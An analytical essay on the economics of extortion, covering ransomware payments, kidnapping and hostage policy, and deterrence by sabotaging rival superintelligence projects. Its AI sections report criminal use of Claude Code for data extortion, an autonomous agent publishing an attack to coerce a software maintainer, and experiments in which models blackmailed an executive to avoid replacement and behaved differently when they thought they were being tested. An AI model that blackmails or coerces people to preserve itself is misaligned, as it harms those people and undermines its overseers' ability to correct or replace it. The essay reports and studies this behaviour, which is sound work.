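The latest figures mostly come from companies that sell products or services to victims and have some reason to show that their customers are resisting successfully. Chainalysis, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, counted about $820 million in ransomware payments in 2025 and estimated that 28% of victims paid, a record low. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports that Chainalysis first put the 2024 total at $813 million and later raised it to $892 million, so the apparent fall in 2025 may disappear as Chainalysis traces more payments.

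A lower payment rate doesn't necessarily mean less damage. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives Chainalysis's payment rate for 2024 as 63.8%, so about 36 of every 100 victims refused to pay that year. Gangs claimed 50% more attacks in 2025. On these figures, there were 150 victims in 2025 for every 100 in 2024, and about 108 of them refused. The number of refusals would have tripled while the gangs' income hardly changed.

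The real increase was probably smaller. SC Media's *Cyber extortion success rate declining* reports that 23% of victims paid in the third quarter of 2025, according to Coveware, a response firm that negotiates with gangs. Coveware's rate for late 2024 was only slightly higher. Veeam, which sells backup software and now owns Coveware, puts the payment rate at a new low in its *Cyber Extortion Report Q2 2026* (2026).

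Some victims still pay a great deal. In the second quarter of 2026, the average payment in Coveware's cases rose to $1.88 million while the median fell to $150,000, according to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026). A few very large payments account for much of the gap, including some from law firms whose clients' records a gang had stolen. These firms are powerful targets in the sense used here, because they hold secrets that matter a lot to other people. Coveware thinks paying to keep stolen data private has almost no value. In late 2025, 19% of victims paid when gangs only stole data, according to TechRadar's *The end of ransomware?*.

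The cost of an attack also varies with the size of the victim. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) distinguishes cheap mass attacks on medium-sized companies from expensive, targeted attacks on large ones. Mass attackers generally demand less, and their victims pay more often than average.

### Change Healthcare

Gangs have a reason to keep their promises, since later victims won't pay a gang that is known for cheating. Of the 119 Dutch victims who paid, 3 never got a key, 8 got one that was late or faulty, and 9 faced another demand. These counts are probably too low, and victims may never find out that a gang kept their data. One manufacturer got its missing keys by pointing out how much withholding them would hurt the gang's reputation. Another company paid €10,000, and the gang then demanded about €1.3 million more. The company refused and spent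 at least €2.5 million on recovery.

A ransomware gang's reputation is worth little when the gang is about to close, as Change Healthcare learned. The company, part of UnitedHealth Group, processes insurance claims and payments for American doctors, hospitals and pharmacies. On 21 February 2024, a hacker working with a gang called BlackCat encrypted its systems after stealing data about more than half of the American population. UnitedHealth paid $22 million in bitcoin. Its chief executive, Andrew Witty, later told Congress that the decision to pay was his and that he made it to protect patients' information.

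BlackCat rented its software to hackers, called affiliates, for a share of the ransom. This time its managers apparently kept the whole payment and shut the gang down. The affiliate complained on a criminal forum that it had received nothing and still had the data. In April another gang, RansomHub, published some of the files and demanded a second payment. RansomHub later removed Change Healthcare from its website, and it isn't publicly known whether anyone paid.

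UnitedHealth had paid for a promise from people who couldn't speak for everyone who held the data. Police pressure may also have made the promise less reliable. The FBI had seized some of BlackCat's websites two months earlier, and a gang that expects to close soon has little reason to protect its reputation. If victims understand this, police raids may discourage them from paying even when the gang survives. But a victim who pays during the gang's last weeks may get nothing in return.

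UnitedHealth put its own costs for 2024 at about $3.1 billion, roughly 140 times the ransom. Many patients couldn't use their insurance to fill prescriptions, and hospitals and doctors couldn't get paid. In an American Hospital Association survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals, 74% reported a direct effect on patient care, such as delays in getting insurers to approve treatment. In an American Medical Association survey, 55% of responding practices said that owners had used their own money to cover expenses. Both associations were asking for financial help at the time, and practices in trouble were probably more likely to respond. UnitedHealth lent providers about $9 billion without interest, which helped with late payments but didn't replace lost income. The company took about nine months to fully restore its claims service.

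Most of these losses came from the encryption. Even a gang that kept its word could have prevented only some of them after UnitedHealth paid, so the company's best chance to avoid them was before the attack. The hackers got in through a remote-access system that didn't require a second proof of identity, and the attack disabled the backups.

### Banning payments

If no victim ever paid, ransomware gangs would have little reason to attack. But each victim may do better by paying, even though its payment encourages attacks on others. A ban on ransom payments is meant to solve this problem by committing victims to refuse, much as some governments refuse to pay for hostages.

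The British government proposed such a ban in January 2025 and said in July that it would go ahead. Mondaq's *The UK's Ransomware Strategy* reports that 72% of respondents to the government's consultation were in favour. The plan then seemed to lose momentum, but on 3 December 2026 the government announced that it would include the ban in its National Security Bill. The ban would cover public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure such as power stations, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world*.

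The ban isn't yet law. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms* notes that the government gave no timetable and didn't explain how it would enforce the ban. Organisations that pay could face fines, and the ban would also apply when criminals only steal data, as Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026) reports. Private companies outside the ban could still pay. Medium and large ones would have to report an attack within 72 hours, according to Eastern Eye's *UK plans ransomware payment ban for hospitals, schools and councils*.

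The fines might have to be very large. If a hospital would lose £5 million by refusing and the gang wants £1 million, paying saves it £4 million, so a fine below that wouldn't remove the financial incentive to pay. Many officials, though, would obey the law whatever the fine. An exception for emergencies would spare patients, but gangs would learn from it which services to disrupt.

Gangs also have to know about the ban when they choose their victims. Some participants at a workshop held in early 2025 by RUSI, a British defence think tank, doubted that the ban would prevent many attacks, because most attackers are opportunists who don't single out Britain. British victims probably make up less than 10% of the world total. Suppose the organisations covered by the ban make up 2% of a gang's victims. If a quarter of all victims used to pay, the ban lowers the gang's overall payment rate from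 25% to 24.5%, which a gang that attacks whatever it can break into would hardly notice.

The ban could work better against gangs that pick their targets, but these gangs may first attack hospitals to test whether they refuse to pay. If 30 organisations each lose an extra £1 million because they can't pay, the test costs £30 million. If gangs then make 20 fewer attacks a year, each of which would have cost £3 million, the country saves £60 million a year. If they attack British private companies instead and do as much damage, it saves nothing. Computer Weekly's *Ransomware bans won't stop ransomware. Resilience might* predicts this kind of shift. North Carolina has barred public bodies from paying since 2021, and Florida since 2022. Attacks on public bodies in both states have continued, although there may have been more without the bans.

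Patients would suffer some of the harm from the test. In June 2024 hackers encrypted the systems of Synnovis, which ran blood tests for several London hospitals, and the company refused to pay. Hospitals postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 procedures, and the hackers published patients' data. One hospital trust later found that a long wait for a blood test had contributed to a patient's death. Paying might not have prevented these delays, since restoring encrypted systems takes time even with a working key. The £90 million that the government announced with the ban is for small and medium-sized businesses, not hospitals.

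Meurs and his co-authors oppose outright bans because they could ruin victims without working backups. They prefer a tax on ransoms or a legal cap. Under a cap, a victim could truthfully tell a gang that the law forbids paying more. A cap would reduce the gangs' income and still leave room for a deal, but it would deter fewer attacks than a ban that everyone expected to be enforced. I think the case for the British ban depends mainly on whether the government pays for better backups first, because a hospital that can restore its own systems loses much less by refusing to pay.

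### Criminals who use AI

AI could make extortion cheaper for criminals. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its programming assistant, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. The criminal also used Claude to help decide which data to take, suggest ransoms based on victims' finances, and draft the demands. Anthropic banned the accounts involved. The number of victims who paid isn't publicly known.

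Other criminals have automated the bargaining. The security firm EclecticIQ reported in July 2025 that a gang called GLOBAL GROUP offered its affiliates chatbots to negotiate with victims. Meurs and his co-authors expect attackers to set a low fixed price when haggling would cost more than it brings in. Cheap chatbots would make haggling worthwhile with smaller victims too. In August 2025, researchers at New York University described a prototype that used language models to run a whole ransomware attack, including a personalised ransom note, for about 70 cents per run. They tested it in a laboratory, so it doesn't show what criminals can do against a well-defended company.

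AI may not make each threat more wasteful. If it helps criminals understand a victim's finances, they are less likely to demand more than the victim will pay, so fewer negotiations may fail. But if extortion becomes cheaper and more profitable, there will be more of it, and the total damage could rise even if a smaller share of victims refuse to pay.

An AI agent may also pressure people without a criminal directing it. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that a volunteer who maintained a widely used piece of software rejected a contribution from an autonomous agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent then published an article attacking him, which the paper describes as an attempt to coerce him into changing his mind. The agent had not threatened him first, so he could not have avoided the harm by giving in.

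### Models that chose blackmail

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) tested whether models would choose extortion by themselves. In the experiment, a model managed email for a fictional company. It learned from the messages that an executive called Kyle was going to replace it with another system that afternoon, and that he was having an affair. The researchers ran each of 16 models 100 times per version of the experiment and recorded how often it used the affair to try to stop him.

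In one version, the model also had instructions to serve American interests, while the company was moving away from that goal. In another, the model had no assigned goal and its replacement would have the same priorities. The table shows, for some of the models, the share of runs in which the model blackmailed Kyle.

| | Goal conflict and replacement | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
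| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

No model blackmailed Kyle when it faced neither replacement nor a goal conflict. GPT-4.1 blackmailed him only when it had a goal to protect, which suggests that its assigned task mattered more than its survival. Instructions that included a ban on using personal affairs as leverage cut Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

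The test measured whether models would make a threat. Kyle never got the chance to refuse, so we don't know whether a model would have exposed the affair after a refusal. In a few runs, a model revealed the affair to Kyle's wife or to the whole company without asking for anything first.

The set-up was also contrived. The researchers kept revising the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave more often, and they made every honest option look hopeless. The emails contained little besides the affair and the replacement, so a model might have treated the affair as a clue it was meant to use. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites an experiment that supports this objection. Ten models blackmailed 38.73% of the time by default, but only 1.21% of the time when they could take their concerns to an outside channel.

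The models may also have just been playing along with an obvious test. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether the situation was real, it blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it thought it was being tested. This suggests that the experiment may have understated the danger, but the result is hard to interpret because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what determines its actions.

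Newer models differ widely in how often they blackmail. The forum post *From 8B to Frontier* reports a rerun of the scenario on 22 models from nine developers. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 blackmailed in 0–1% of runs, even when told that no human would review their actions. Gemini 3.1 Pro blackmailed in 95% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 99%. An instruction not to endanger people reduced the rate from 95% to 10% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, but only to 64% for V4 Pro.

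The rates may be low partly because models recognise a famous test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 said in its answers that the situation was a test. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) describes a small replication in which every model refused to blackmail, although some answers broke off early. It concludes that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Teaching Claude Why* that training can reduce blackmail without teaching models the test itself. They experimented on models whose initial training ended before the blackmail scenario became public. They think the older Claude models blackmailed because nearly all their safety training consisted of ordinary chats, so a model acting alone in a dramatic situation fell back on what it had learned from stories about AI.

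Training a model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which it behaved well reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, averaged over three tests including blackmail. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, worked about as well. Since those conversations looked nothing like the blackmail test, the improvement is more likely to carry over to new situations.

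A model that rarely blackmails in a test may still misbehave in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas resembling the test and hardly ever blackmailed, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on such dilemmas.

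## Kidnapping for ransom

A kidnapper who kills a hostage has nothing left to sell, whereas a ransomware gang loses almost nothing by publishing a victim's files. The killing also attracts the police and makes the next family less willing to deal. A commercial kidnapper, who only wants money, would therefore prefer not to carry out his threat, which makes it a threat in Schelling's strict sense. Killing the hostage is wasteful for both him and the family whenever the family would have paid a ransom he would have accepted.

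Most kidnappers seem to be after money. According to Control Risks, a consultancy that helps companies handle kidnappings, financially motivated criminals were the main kidnappers in every region in 2017, and 94% of victims were locals.

Political groups may also kill a hostage to gain publicity, punish an enemy government or frighten its citizens into staying away. Suppose a group values the publicity from a killing at $2 million, and the hostage's government would pay up to $5 million to save the hostage. The killing serves the group's aims, but both sides would do better with a ransom of $3 million. The killing is wasteful for the two of them as long as such a deal exists. There may be none if the government believes that any ransom would lead to more deaths later. Faure (2015) notes that in negotiations with terrorists, the two sides' offers and demands seldom overlap at first, and that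 terrorists often want things governments normally can't give, such as weapons or a public apology.

### Why insurers haggle

Companies can insure their staff against kidnapping, but kidnappers who expect an insurer to pay have a reason to take more hostages and demand larger ransoms. Briggs (2006), in *Is K&R Coverage a Risky Business?*, recounts that this worried the British prime minister Margaret Thatcher enough that she had the industry investigated in the 1980s. Anja Shortland (2016), in *Governing kidnap for ransom*, argues that insurers have largely contained the problem by cooperating with one another.

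About 20 firms sell this insurance, and all work through Lloyd's of London, an insurance marketplace. They can make money only if kidnappings stay rare and ransoms stay predictable. Each firm is tempted to settle quickly for a large sum, because that gets its own client home while future victims and their insurers bear most of the cost. Good Authority's *Kidnapping for ransom works like a market* (2016), also by Shortland, explains that Lloyd's can exclude a firm that breaks the agreed rules. An excluded firm loses access to the confidential information it needs to set prices.

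The insurers are trying to prevent what happened in Somalia. For decades, Somali pirates hijacked a few ships a year and released the hostages for low six-figure sums. Then nervous negotiators offered millions to speed up the releases, and piracy grew until it threatened world trade, according to The Conversation's *Inside the ransom business*.

The insurers' negotiators therefore haggle slowly. *The Economics of Kidnap Insurance* (Conversable Economist, 2017) quotes Shortland's account of a Mexican case in which kidnappers demanded $1 million for a businessman and threatened to mutilate him. A consultant told the family that earlier cases nearby had settled for around $100,000. The hostage's brother offered $40,000, then raised the offer in smaller and smaller steps. After 16 days the hostage's wife pawned her wedding and engagement rings, which brought the total to $99,814. The kidnappers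 accepted and released the hostage.

The shrinking steps matter because holding out benefits a kidnapper only while the next increase exceeds the cost of waiting. Suppose guards, food and the risk of discovery cost him $7,000 a week. If the family's offer rises by $20,000 in the first week and $8,000 in the second, and he expects only about $3,000 more from a third, he should settle after the second week, even if he suspects the family has more. An odd final figure and a pawned ring help persuade him that it has no more. *The Price of a Life*, a chapter by Shortland, describes these as psychologically costly signals that the money has run out.

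In Fearon's account of war, each side's incentive to misrepresent what it knows can prevent a deal. In a kidnapping, misrepresentation helps the family get a cheaper deal, as long as the kidnapper doesn't find out. Employers therefore don't tell their staff about the insurance, since a hostage could reveal it. Where possible, a relative or a struggling subsidiary negotiates, so that the kidnapper never deals with the rich parent company.

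Negotiators also advise families never to raise an offer in response to a threat. A kidnapper can divide his threat into smaller ones, as Schelling recommended, and threaten a beating first and an amputation later. If each threat brings in more money, he has good reason to make a worse one. Shortland (2019), in *Held to ransom*, argues that the hostage is safer if the negotiator responds by changing the subject, although it takes a calm adviser to persuade a family of this.

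Ideally the ransom only covers the kidnapper's costs, so that nobody else takes up kidnapping. For many years, pirates in the Niger Delta reliably returned hostages within a week for about $10,000. According to RUSI's *Insurance as Crime Governance*, ransomware insurers haven't managed anything similar, partly because they haven't agreed on how to negotiate.

### Trusting a kidnapper

Even after agreeing on a price, the payer can't be sure that the kidnapper will keep his promise to release the hostage. Once the kidnapper has the money, he might demand more, or kill the hostage to get rid of a witness. Schelling imagined a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner wants to promise silence but has no way to make the promise believable. Schelling suggested that the prisoner could confess to a shameful act, or commit one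 in front of the kidnapper, so that the kidnapper could blackmail him if he talked.

The kidnapper has to trust the family too. The police may be waiting at the handover, and Faure mentions authorities paying with counterfeit money. Insurers' consultants manage the delivery partly to reassure the kidnapper that he will get what he agreed to. They first check that the person on the phone has a living hostage.

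Insurers also give kidnappers a reason to keep their word. A family will probably deal with a given gang only once, but the insurers may meet it again, and they share what they know. Shortland writes in a summary of her book *Kidnap* that they minimally reward honest kidnappers and punish murderous ones in later trades. This works better than it does with ransomware, because a warlord who controls a valley can't easily close and reopen under another name, as a ransomware gang can.

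Companies can often avoid kidnappings by paying whoever holds power locally, though they seldom do so openly. A security consultant might tell them which hotel, taxi firm or guard company to use, or suggest that they fund a community project. Suppose a local chief earns $60,000 a year from visiting companies and could get $100,000 by kidnapping one of their engineers. If all the companies would then leave, his lost income would exceed the ransom in less than two years. The consultants make it believable that they would all leave, because they advise many companies at once.

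A chief like this also has a reason to stop others from kidnapping his customers. In another of Shortland's cases, kidnappers in Yemen demanded $500,000 for an aid worker. A former British special forces officer went to Aden and opened indirect talks with tribal elders. After 36 days a local sheikh indicated that a new generator for his village would be enough. The aid organisation agreed, got its employee back unharmed and went on working there. Such arrangements fail where rival groups are fighting over territory, because companies don't know whom to pay.

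### How often hostages come home

Shortland reports that 97% to 98% of insured victims of criminal kidnappings return safely. For kidnappings motivated by money, she puts the risk of death during negotiations at 2% with insurance and 9% without, according to The Economist's *How kidnapping insurance keeps a lid on ransom inflation*. In the cases that Control Risks handled between 2000 and 2014, captors freed the hostages 85.5% of the time, 6% of hostages escaped and 2.5% died, according to a 2019 Washington Times review of her book. Shortland's sources indicate that 81% of kidnappings in 2016 lasted less than a week.

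We can't attribute the whole difference between 2% and 9% to good negotiators. Insured victims often work for large companies that also provide guards and training, and kidnappers may treat a foreign engineer more carefully than a local shopkeeper. Kidnappers rarely know who has insurance, so the policy itself probably doesn't change how they behave. Most of these figures also come from an industry that benefits from looking reliable, and few kidnappings appear in official statistics.

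Even so, commercial kidnappers seem to carry out very few of their threats to kill. Few insured victims die, and most of those deaths result from existing illnesses or escape attempts. Most of the harm comes from the kidnapping itself, which victims suffer before anyone has refused a ransom demand.

### When the demand goes to a government

If the United Nations or a government has listed the kidnappers' group as terrorist, insurers cannot legally help pay the ransom. Some governments then pay in secret. They have no obvious limit on what they can afford and often want a quick settlement, so ransoms can reach millions of dollars.

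Economists have long treated such incidents as bargaining problems. *A Theoretical Analysis of Transnational Terrorism* (Sandler, Tschirhart and Cauley, 1983) models negotiations in which neither side is certain of the outcome. *Terrorism in a Bargaining Framework* (Atkinson, Sandler and Tschirhart, 1987) applies a theory in which both sides lose something by waiting. Each side decides how much to ask for by weighing better terms against a longer wait, and it estimates the wait from how fast it expects the other side to concede. If one side comes to lose more by waiting, it should ask for less.

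On this view, the captors' location matters a great deal. Hostage takers inside a besieged embassy run short of food and sleep and can't leave if they kill someone, whereas kidnappers in a hidden house can wait for months, or kill the hostage and disappear. Delay therefore favours the government in a siege, but may favour the kidnappers in a country like Syria.

The American policy of refusing hostage-takers' demands took shape in March 1973, when Black September, a Palestinian militant group, seized diplomats in Khartoum and demanded that several governments release prisoners. President Richard Nixon said publicly that the United States would not pay blackmail. Shortly after stations broadcast his remarks, the captors killed two Americans and a Belgian, according to HSToday's *A 50-Year-Old Terrorist Innovation Is Still Creating Life and Death Dramas*.

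Embassy seizures later became less common, which strengthened the belief that refusing terrorists' demands deterred them. But governments had also fortified their embassies, and Latin American regimes had destroyed many of the groups that kidnapped diplomats. In 2014 Brian Jenkins, a terrorism expert at the research organisation RAND, called the evidence for deterrence "meager and unconvincing", according to The Times of Israel. He still thought states had good reasons to refuse the demands.

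The American policy was also irrelevant to kidnappers who wanted something from another government. When Brazilian militants kidnapped the American ambassador in 1969, they demanded that Brazil release 15 prisoners, and Brazil did.

### Does refusing prevent kidnappings?

The strongest evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping comes from Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*. They divided countries into three groups according to how often they made concessions, and modeled kidnappings as events with an average rate that could shift at certain dates. They estimate that terrorists' successes in negotiations encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group of countries. For 1978 to 2013, they estimate an increase of 26% to 57%.

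These estimates could be too high. A militant group that is gaining territory can probably both win more concessions and take more hostages, so the concessions needn't be causing the kidnappings. But the explanation that Brandt and his co-authors favour is plausible, because a ransom encourages imitators and pays for the next kidnapping.

*To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), from the American think tank New America, took a less favourable view of refusing to pay. It used public sources to list 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates took hostage between 2001 and 2016. Of the countries it examined, only the United States and Britain strictly refused to make concessions. The third column below shows its count of murders divided by its count of hostages.

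| | Taken hostage | Murdered | Share murdered | Share freed by jihadist groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 225 | 41 | 18% | 25% |
| Britain | 137 | 14 | 10% | 33% |
| Other Western countries | 823 | 35 | 4% | 81% (EU only) |

New America found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens became hostages. Britain and France have about the same population, and kidnappers took 137 British and 143 French hostages, although France often paid. New America thinks instability in places like Iraq and Syria mattered more than nationality.

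However, the number of hostages from each country is weak evidence about deterrence, because it doesn't account for how many aid workers, journalists and contractors each country had in dangerous places. The list also depends on public reports. If governments and companies that pay keep many kidnappings quiet, the list will undercount hostages from countries that pay, which would hide some of the deterrent effect of refusing.

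The difference in deaths is harder to explain away, but refusing to pay ransoms can't account for all of it. ISIS and the groups it grew out of murdered 13 of the 15 Americans they took, and they had reasons to kill Americans whatever Washington's policy on ransoms. Without those 15, the share of American hostages murdered falls from 18% to 13%, still about three times the figure for other Western countries. The best comparison is between hostages held by the same captor in the same country. ISIS released 14 of the 16 continental Europeans it held in Syria and none of the four Americans. This suggests ransoms saved lives, though four is a very small sample and the United States was bombing ISIS when the group murdered the first of them, the journalist James Foley.

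French hostage deaths can be compared before and after July 2010, when France tried to rescue an aid worker, Michel Germaneau, from al-Qaeda's branch in North Africa. The raid failed, his captors murdered him, and President Nicolas Sarkozy resolved to take a harder line. Of the 16 French hostages on New America's list who died, 12 died after that raid. But at least five of the deaths, including Germaneau's, resulted from actual or threatened rescues. In jihadist cases, such rescues killed the hostage about a fifth of the time. France also kept paying some ransoms, so its experience is better evidence of the danger of raids than of the effects of refusing to pay.

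### Who gains when a state refuses

These findings don't necessarily conflict. If ransoms encourage kidnappers to seize any Westerner they can find, every country benefits when one stops paying, and the one that stops may gain no more than the others. Comparing countries would then show no benefit from refusing, even if there would be far fewer kidnappings if every country refused.

We can make a rough estimate for a single country by combining the two sets of figures. Suppose kidnappers would take 100 of its citizens if it refused to pay, and between 164 and 187 if it paid. With the American murder rate of 18%, refusing would lead to 18 murders. With the other countries' rate of 4%, paying would lead to 7 or 8. Refusing would therefore prevent 64 to 87 kidnappings but lead to 10 or 11 more murders. To reduce murders, refusing would have to prevent more than three quarters of kidnappings,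 but by these estimates it would prevent only 39% to 47%.

That comparison probably overstates the harm of refusing. Some of the Americans would have died anyway, and the calculation leaves out what the kidnappers do with the money. At $2 million each, ransoms for 164 hostages would come to $328 million, which could pay for attacks that kill many more than 11 people. Political concessions can do even more harm. In 2011 Israel released 1,027 prisoners in exchange for one soldier, Gilad Shalit. One of those prisoners, Yahya Sinwar, went on to plan the attack of October 2023, in which Hamas and its allies took 251 hostages.

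A powerful state has more reason to refuse kidnappers' demands than a small one. It has citizens all over the world and expects to face many more kidnappings, so it benefits more from the deterrence that refusing creates. A country that has one citizen kidnapped every ten years would mostly be protecting other countries' citizens by refusing. A powerful state also controls more that kidnappers want, including prisoners and foreign policy, so they may target its citizens even if they think it will probably refuse.

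A hostage gets none of this benefit, because the kidnapping that refusal might have deterred has already happened. A traveller might favour a strict policy before leaving home, then beg the government to break it once kidnapped. The government is also tempted to break it when the hostage's family appears on television. *To Bargain or Not To Bargain* (1988), by Harvey Lapan and Todd Sandler, uses game theory to analyse when a government would want to commit in advance to not negotiating. A government would gain little from this commitment if kidnappers didn't believe it, or if they wanted publicity more than concessions.

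Kidnappers have good reason to doubt the American commitment. The journalist Joel Simon told PopMatters that the United States negotiated with the Taliban over a captured soldier, Bowe Bergdahl, but wouldn't have done so over a journalist. It also negotiates with Iran over prisoners. *Four Myths About Ransoms* recounts that an official reportedly told Foley's family they could face prosecution if they paid a ransom. In June 2015 President Barack Obama stated that families wouldn't face criminal charges for paying, according to S-RM's *Ransom policy reforms in the US and UK*. This spared families a cruel choice, but it also gave kidnappers reason to think that some Americans might still pay. Britain, by contrast, stopped insurers from reimbursing ransoms paid to terrorists.

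Refusing to pay also can't divert kidnappers to other victims if they don't choose their victims by nationality. Pirates who seize a ship take whoever is aboard, and gunmen who stop a car may not check passports until later. A hostage from a country that refuses to pay can still be useful to them. RUSI's *Closing the Gap*, by Shortland and Tom Keatinge, argues that terrorists abuse such hostages to put pressure on governments that do pay. Murdering one can raise the ransom for the remaining captives, so the kidnappers can benefit even if nobody would have paid for the person they killed.

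Shortland and Keatinge conclude that a ban on ransom payments that only some governments respect is worse than a universal ban or no ban at all. They would like every government to refuse to pay eventually, but think few are ready to. In the meantime, they would let families and companies pay terrorists, with insurers or new international bodies keeping the ransoms down. ISIS released most of its European hostages for ransom, so even a group that films its murders can be willing to bargain. But I doubt insurers could keep ransoms as low as they do with ordinary criminals, because a group that gains from killing a hostage has much less reason to accept a small offer.

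## Threats to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project

A government that fears a rival's AI project could also gain by carrying out a threat to sabotage it, because wrecking the project would remove the danger. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a theory of deterrence on this incentive. The theory concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google. Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, then ran a company that supplies training data.

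"Superintelligence Strategy" (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a great power would disable a rival's AI project before letting the rival build an AI that could dominate it. If every state expects this, none has much reason to try to build one. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers refrain from attacking because the victim could still destroy the attacker.

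### How it would work

States would begin by watching one another's leading AI projects, at first through spies and hackers, and later through inspections if they could agree on them. They would mainly look for what "Superintelligence Strategy" calls an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own and design their successors. A recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. It could also produce an AI that its developers can't control, which would endanger their allies as well as their rivals.

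A state that saw a rival getting close to superintelligence would try quiet methods first. An insider or a hacker could corrupt the training data or the model itself, so that the finished system performed badly. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, is the precedent for this kind of sabotage. If that failed, the state could openly use cyberattacks to shut down a data centre's power or cooling. Missile strikes on data centres would be the last resort against the project itself, but the state could escalate further by threatening things unrelated to AI.

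Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states are already in this situation, but they don't expect it to stay stable without effort. They want rivals to discuss the ladder of responses in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a general war, and they want companies to build large data centres far from cities. Inspections would help states tell dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, and controls would keep AI chips away from reckless governments and groups.

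Their oddest condition is that the projects should stay vulnerable to attack. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar vulnerability in 1972, when they agreed to limit missile defences, because a country that could block retaliation might be tempted to strike first. For now, AI projects are easy to attack. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that the largest data centres give off too much heat to be easily buried. They also consider security at most AI companies lax, and think a powerful state could block supplies of the best chips for months or years.

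### Why the threat is easy to believe

Unlike nuclear retaliation, sabotage can prevent the harm a state fears. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore describe MAIM as pre-emption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

They make this point against *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, in which Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue that sabotage lacks the reliable retaliation and clear attribution of nuclear deterrence. The reply is that the prospect of losing a project can deter a state even if it would never learn who was responsible. That seems right, though the victim has to suspect sabotage. If a corrupted training run looks like an ordinary software fault, the developers may just start again.

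Suppose country A thinks there is a 30% chance that country B's project will succeed, in which case A would lose 100 units of value. If A does nothing, it loses 30 on average. If sabotage is sure to work and A loses only 10 by carrying it out, A prefers sabotage, and would as long as B's chance of success was above 10%. A therefore doesn't need to stake its reputation or give up control of the decision to be believed when it announces that it would sabotage the project, and Schelling would call this announcement a warning.

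Carrying out the threat is still wasteful if a better agreement is possible. Suppose A and B could both halt their most dangerous research and check that the other had done so, losing 2 each. Suppose also that B would lose 20 in equipment and work if A sabotaged it, and expects to gain 15 if A leaves it alone.

| | A | B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| B continues and A does nothing | −30 | +15 | −15 |
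| A sabotages B's project | −10 | −20 | −30 |
| Both halt and verify it | −2 | −2 | −4 |

Both countries prefer the halt to sabotage. But B would refuse the halt if it didn't fear sabotage, because it would expect to gain by continuing. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly describe deterrence as a path to cooperation, since governments that won't volunteer for inspections might accept them under pressure. In this example, sabotage is also worse for the two countries together than doing nothing. The rest of the world might still benefit from sabotage if the project could have escaped its developers' control.

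A halt may not be possible without verification, because B could promise to stop and carry on in secret, leaving A with most of the original risk. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reject a voluntary moratorium partly for this reason. They add that armed forces want many of the capabilities a moratorium would forbid, such as hacking. B's inability to make a credible promise is Fearon's commitment problem again, and it may lead A to choose sabotage even though both sides would prefer a halt they could trust.

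### Would it deter anyone?

Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and his colleagues object that a state would lose about as much by halting its project as by having a rival sabotage it. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this objection and attribute a similar one to David Abecassis. If B lost 20 by halting in the example above, B might as well continue and hope that the sabotage failed.

Proponents reply that sabotage threats can be useful even against a state that won't stop. Such a state would have to spend money and time on defences, which would slow its research, and it would face increasingly severe responses. Threats could also apply to particular methods, such as a recursion, so a state could comply by choosing safer ones. The last point seems most persuasive to me, because a state that can keep most of its AI programme by giving up one method has a lot to lose by refusing.

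Rehman and his colleagues also call the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that seeking total dominance is the coercive act, and that sabotage would be self-defence. The right description depends on what the project would do, and the two governments would probably disagree about that.

### Seeing what a rival is doing

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Arnold (2025) argues that states would find it harder to follow one another's progress than the proposal assumes. A satellite can photograph a data centre but can't show what its computers are doing. A sudden advance could also take a rival by surprise.

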